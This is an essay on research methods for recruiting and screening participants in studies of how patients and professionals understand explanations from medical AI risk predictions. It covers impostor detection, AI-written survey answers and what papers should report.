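Researchers who can't run a full clinical study can still do better than an unscreened crowdsourced sample. The simplest step is to screen a platform's members for a diagnosis, as *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* did on Prolific. It recruited both its 51 participants with diabetes and its 45 health professionals there, and paid them $10 an hour.

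The patients were less typical of a crowdsourced sample than one might expect. Twenty-three were over 50, 24 had lived with diabetes for more than ten years, and 29 had a degree. They came from ten countries, but the records in the dashboard came from clinics in Slovenia.

Participants used the dashboard to answer questions about other people's records and had to justify their answers.

| Task | Patients who answered correctly | Professionals who answered correctly |
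|---|---|---|
| Judge how serious a patient's risk is and whether it is improving | 76% | 91% |
| Suggest ways to lower the risk | 88% | 100% |
| Say why the risk is high or low | 88% | 96% |
| Compare a patient with recommended values and other patients | 65% | 73% |

About 94% of the patients rated the summary of a patient's health values at least somewhat easy to understand, although a third couldn't make the comparison correctly. When suggesting ways to lower the risk, 69% of the patients used the dashboard's list of recommendations, which came from counterfactual explanations. The professionals relied on the list less.

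The researchers conclude that patients over 50 struggled. Of this group, 58% could not fully justify their suggestions for lowering the risk, and 50% could not fully justify their comparisons. Younger patients also had trouble, with failure rates of a little over 50% and about 40%, by a rough calculation from the published totals. With 23 older and 28 younger patients, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The dashboard seems to have been hard for patients in general, and the evidence that older patients struggled more is weak.

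Screening for a diagnosis recruits people who know the disease and costs little more than an ordinary online study. But it leaves out patients who are too ill or too unfamiliar with computers to use a platform. It also depends on people telling the truth about their health, and the paper's account of recruitment mentions no check on the diagnosis.

If the explanation is for people who don't yet have the disease, it makes more sense to recruit participants who are older or at higher risk. Quotas can work well for recruitment. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults from an online panel, with quotas for sex, education and generation. Half the participants had no bachelor's degree, a third were baby boomers and 53% had low health literacy.

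Participants read six invented scenarios in which a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator or a doctor with an AI. They trusted the doctor with the AI least. People with higher numeracy or health literacy were more trusting overall, so a sample of graduates would probably have overestimated trust.

However, quotas for age and education don't turn members of the public into patients. Rossi and colleagues write about what "patients" prefer, but their participants only had to be adults who could read English, and the published participant characteristics don't include diagnoses.

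For a study of explanations, the most useful quota is for predicted risk, despite the cost of screening. But if everyone at high risk is 70 and everyone at low risk is 30, a difference between the two groups could come from anything that changes with age, such as eyesight. Including some healthy 70-year-olds and some 45-year-old heavy smokers makes it possible to separate the effects of risk and age.

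Another option is to run a crowdsourced pilot and then a smaller study on patients. The pilot removes unreadable labels and ambiguous questions at little cost, but it could also remove the explanation that patients would have understood best. It seems safer to drop only versions that most people misread, and to take at least two into the patient study even if crowdsourced participants clearly preferred one.

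The two stages should share some material. If the pilot uses an invented patient and the second stage uses patients' own predictions, the researcher can't tell whether a different result comes from the people or the task. Giving patients the invented case first and their own prediction afterwards solves this and adds only a few minutes. The patient study also has to be large enough for its result to override the pilot's. Even the 174 people in the hospital half of the NoteAid study were too few to show that the program helped them as much as it helped Mechanical Turk workers.

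### Designs that start from patients

Patients can also judge explanations written for somebody else. The researcher can then choose the predicted risks without giving anyone frightening news, and the participants still know what the disease and its treatment are like. Stroud and colleagues did this with four vignettes, including one about a smartwatch that monitors heart rhythm and one about a system that warns of sepsis after surgery.

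This design leaves out most of the fear and hope that come with a real result. Researchers also cannot be sure that patients keep the invented case separate from their own. One participant praised the dashboard for giving "precise ways to reduce my risk of diabetes", although the records belonged to strangers and the participant already had diabetes. The main difficulty is finding patients, while ethics review should be easier than for a study with real predictions.

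Researchers can reach patients faster through patient organisations and research registries than through clinics, especially patients with rare conditions. Using a registry, Stroud and colleagues filled and ran three focus groups in October and November 2022. Organisations can also help write questions that make sense to people with the disease. But researchers must spend time building trust, and the people they recruit are unusually well informed. An organisation's members may also have strong opinions about what patients need.

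Sivaprasad and colleagues also collected evidence from a broader group. OPIS, the tool they studied, is a free website that predicts a woman's chance of a live birth over up to six cycles of IVF. It shows a graph with a short text and uses a fairly simple statistical model based on 113,873 women. Users can enter their data, see a prediction and then leave feedback. Of those who left feedback, all 14 health professionals found the result understandable, but 22% of the 48 patients had difficulty understanding it.

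Apart from display problems, the patients' most common complaint was about missing questions. One woman with severe endometriosis wrote that she probably shouldn't rely on the result, because she hadn't been asked about her condition and her real chance must be lower. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly improve the prediction. The website didn't tell users this. A woman in a same-sex relationship pointed out that the question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for her.

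Feature attribution would not have answered these users, because it can only assign shares to inputs the model uses. A healthy crowdsourced participant would have had little reason to notice the missing inputs. This is some of the best evidence for involving patients early, although only 48 users left feedback in more than four years, and they may have been the most dissatisfied.

The most realistic option is to add explanations to a risk consultation that would happen anyway. Patients see their own predictions, the sample contains the risks that occur in the clinic, and a doctor is there to answer questions. PRIMA-AI came close to this. Three months after a patient joined the intervention group, their doctor gained access to a daily estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The screen also listed the inputs that mattered most in general and five that influenced this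 patient's score. Doctors could choose to show the screen to the patient.

The system made no measurable difference: after a year, 39% of the intervention group and 40% of the control group recalled a conversation about what to do if the transplant failed. This was probably because most doctors hardly used the system. One reported looking at it in every visit, and the others in 0% to 30% of visits. They said they lacked time, had to open another tab, received no alert for high scores or saw no immediate use for the number.

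Distress didn't differ between the groups either, but this offers little reassurance because many patients probably never saw the predictions. Even with heavy use, the trial couldn't have isolated the effect of the explanations, because the control group received neither a prediction nor an explanation.

A study of explanations could avoid these problems by showing every patient the prediction and randomly choosing which explanation comes with it. A member of the research team, rather than a busy doctor, should make sure the patient sees the screen, record this, and ask the comprehension questions straight afterwards. This design still needs doctors' time. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, interviewees thought that a health professional might be the best person to help patients interpret AI results, but might need training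 and dedicated time. Some patients wanted to see the result before the appointment, and others wanted someone to go through it with them.

### People who don't have the disease

Online screening works only if people answer honestly, and paid studies give them a reason not to. In the best-known failure, described in *Flagged for Fraud*, researchers used social media to promote a survey for US women with ovarian cancer and received 576 responses in seven hours. Of the respondents, 271 said they were eligible, and the researchers judged 94.5% of their responses fraudulent and the rest suspicious.

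Gray and colleagues discuss a review of 23 health studies that described ways of detecting such impostors. Eighteen of the studies had found impostors, who made up between 3% and 94% of the sample. These figures don't show how common impostors are in general, since researchers who have never had a problem with them are less likely to write about detecting them. Gray and colleagues found no reliable estimate for any discipline.

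Most of the worst cases come from open advertisements on social media. Prolific and similar platforms know more about their members, who often answer health questions long before a particular study appears. This makes lying harder, though still possible.

Studies of rare diseases are especially vulnerable to impostors because there are few real patients to outnumber them. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members and 2% of those without a disease would claim to have it. If 10% of members have the disease, the researcher finds 1,000 patients and 180 impostors, so impostors make up about 15% of the sample. If only 1% have it, the researcher finds 100 patients and 198 impostors, and the share of impostors rises to about two-thirds.

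If impostors answer like other crowdsourced participants, they also make the difference between patients and the crowd look smaller than it is. With 15% impostors in the patient sample, a true difference of 1 point would be measured as 0.85, and with two-thirds impostors, as about a third of a point. In the second case, a researcher could conclude that crowdsourced results carry over to patients even though most of the "patients" were impostors.

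Researchers have several ways of catching impostors:

- They can ask about many conditions in a first survey without revealing which one they need, then repeat the question in the main study and look for contradictions. An invented disease in the list catches people who tick everything.
- They can ask for details that a patient would know. In *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer*, the researchers found 29 impostors who had come through Facebook. They began asking where people had received treatment, and then stopped recruiting on Facebook altogether.
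- They can look for technical signs, such as a sudden burst of replies, several answers from one internet address or nearly identical emails.
- They can hold a short video call, or pay only after checking the data.

None of these is foolproof. *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, collected telephone numbers and ignored suspicious emails. The study team still judged two of the three people in one focus group to be impostors, because what they said about themselves didn't match their forms.

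Strict checks also drive away real patients. A real patient may keep their camera off because treatment has changed their appearance, or ask about payment because they need the money. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* identified seven suspected impostors in two focus groups, but did not treat either sign as sufficient on its own. Gray and colleagues suggest considering a prize draw instead of guaranteed payment, which should put off some impostors but would also leave most genuine patients unpaid.

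The strongest check on participants' diagnoses is to have a clinic send the survey link to its own patients. The clinic knows their diagnoses, and the researcher doesn't need to learn their names. This brings back some of the delays of clinical recruitment, but patients can take part at home and at any time.

### Answers written by AI

Real people with the right diagnosis can still use a chatbot to answer the questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often participants did this in a survey about drones and privacy, which they ran with 250 US participants in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and counted participants who seemed to have used AI to write or edit at least one free-text answer.

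The share was below 10% on Prolific and above 80% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups needed approval ratings above 98% from earlier work, so a high rating on Mechanical Turk is no longer much of a safeguard. The studies that compared Mechanical Turk workers with hospital groups don't have this problem, because they took place before chatbots were widely available. A researcher who repeated them on the same platform today might be testing a language model's comprehension of medical notes rather than the workers'.

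Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used AI, and they could not distinguish people who used it to polish their grammar from people who copied a whole answer from it. The distinction matters for patients because someone who writes poorly or in a second language may have real opinions but need help expressing them.

Pasted text was one of the more reliable signs of AI use. The researchers asked 50 Prolific members not to use AI and found no sign that any of them did, although use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. AI agents that can complete a whole survey on their own were not yet widely available, and no participant used one. In the researchers' tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but not every agent can be relied on to do so.

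Many researchers don't check closely for AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, usually from the style. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors, which are unreliable, particularly for short answers.

In studies of explanations, participants can have a chatbot answer multiple-choice questions about a bar chart, which can raise their objective comprehension scores without leaving any suspicious prose. This would probably also hide differences between explanations, because a chatbot may do about as well with a confusing chart as with a clear one. Researchers should therefore include at least one open question, record pasting and tab switching with participants' consent, and ask participants openly whether they used AI. Patients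 who answer on a researcher's tablet in a clinic are much less likely to cheat, which is an advantage of recruiting there.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own patients only if the paper describes the participants and the task in enough detail. Most of the following information fits into one or two tables:

- The distribution of predicted risks, including how many participants were above the threshold at which a doctor would act. An average hides whether anybody was at high risk.
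- Which participants had the disease, for how long, and who confirmed it. A paper should call people "patients" only if they are patients of the relevant kind.
- Participants' age and education, next to the same figures for the target population.
- Whose data the explanations described: an invented person's, another patient's or the participant's own. If participants had to imagine that a result was theirs, the paper should give the exact instruction.
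- Results for each risk group, with the number of people and the margin of error. Even if a group is too small for firm conclusions, other researchers can combine it with theirs or reweight the results.
- How many people the researchers contacted, enrolled and lost, where they found them and what they paid.
- How many suspected impostors and AI-written answers they excluded, by what rules, and whether the main result changes if these answers stay in.

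According to Gray and colleagues, the common reporting guidelines don't currently require authors to say how they guarded against impostors or how many they found. As editors of *Nursing Reports*, they plan to ask for both whenever a study recruited online. A similar rule that authors report participants' predicted risk would add very little work if they ran the model on their participants anyway. In studies with invented patients, asking participants about their age, smoking and existing illnesses would at least let readers estimate their risk.
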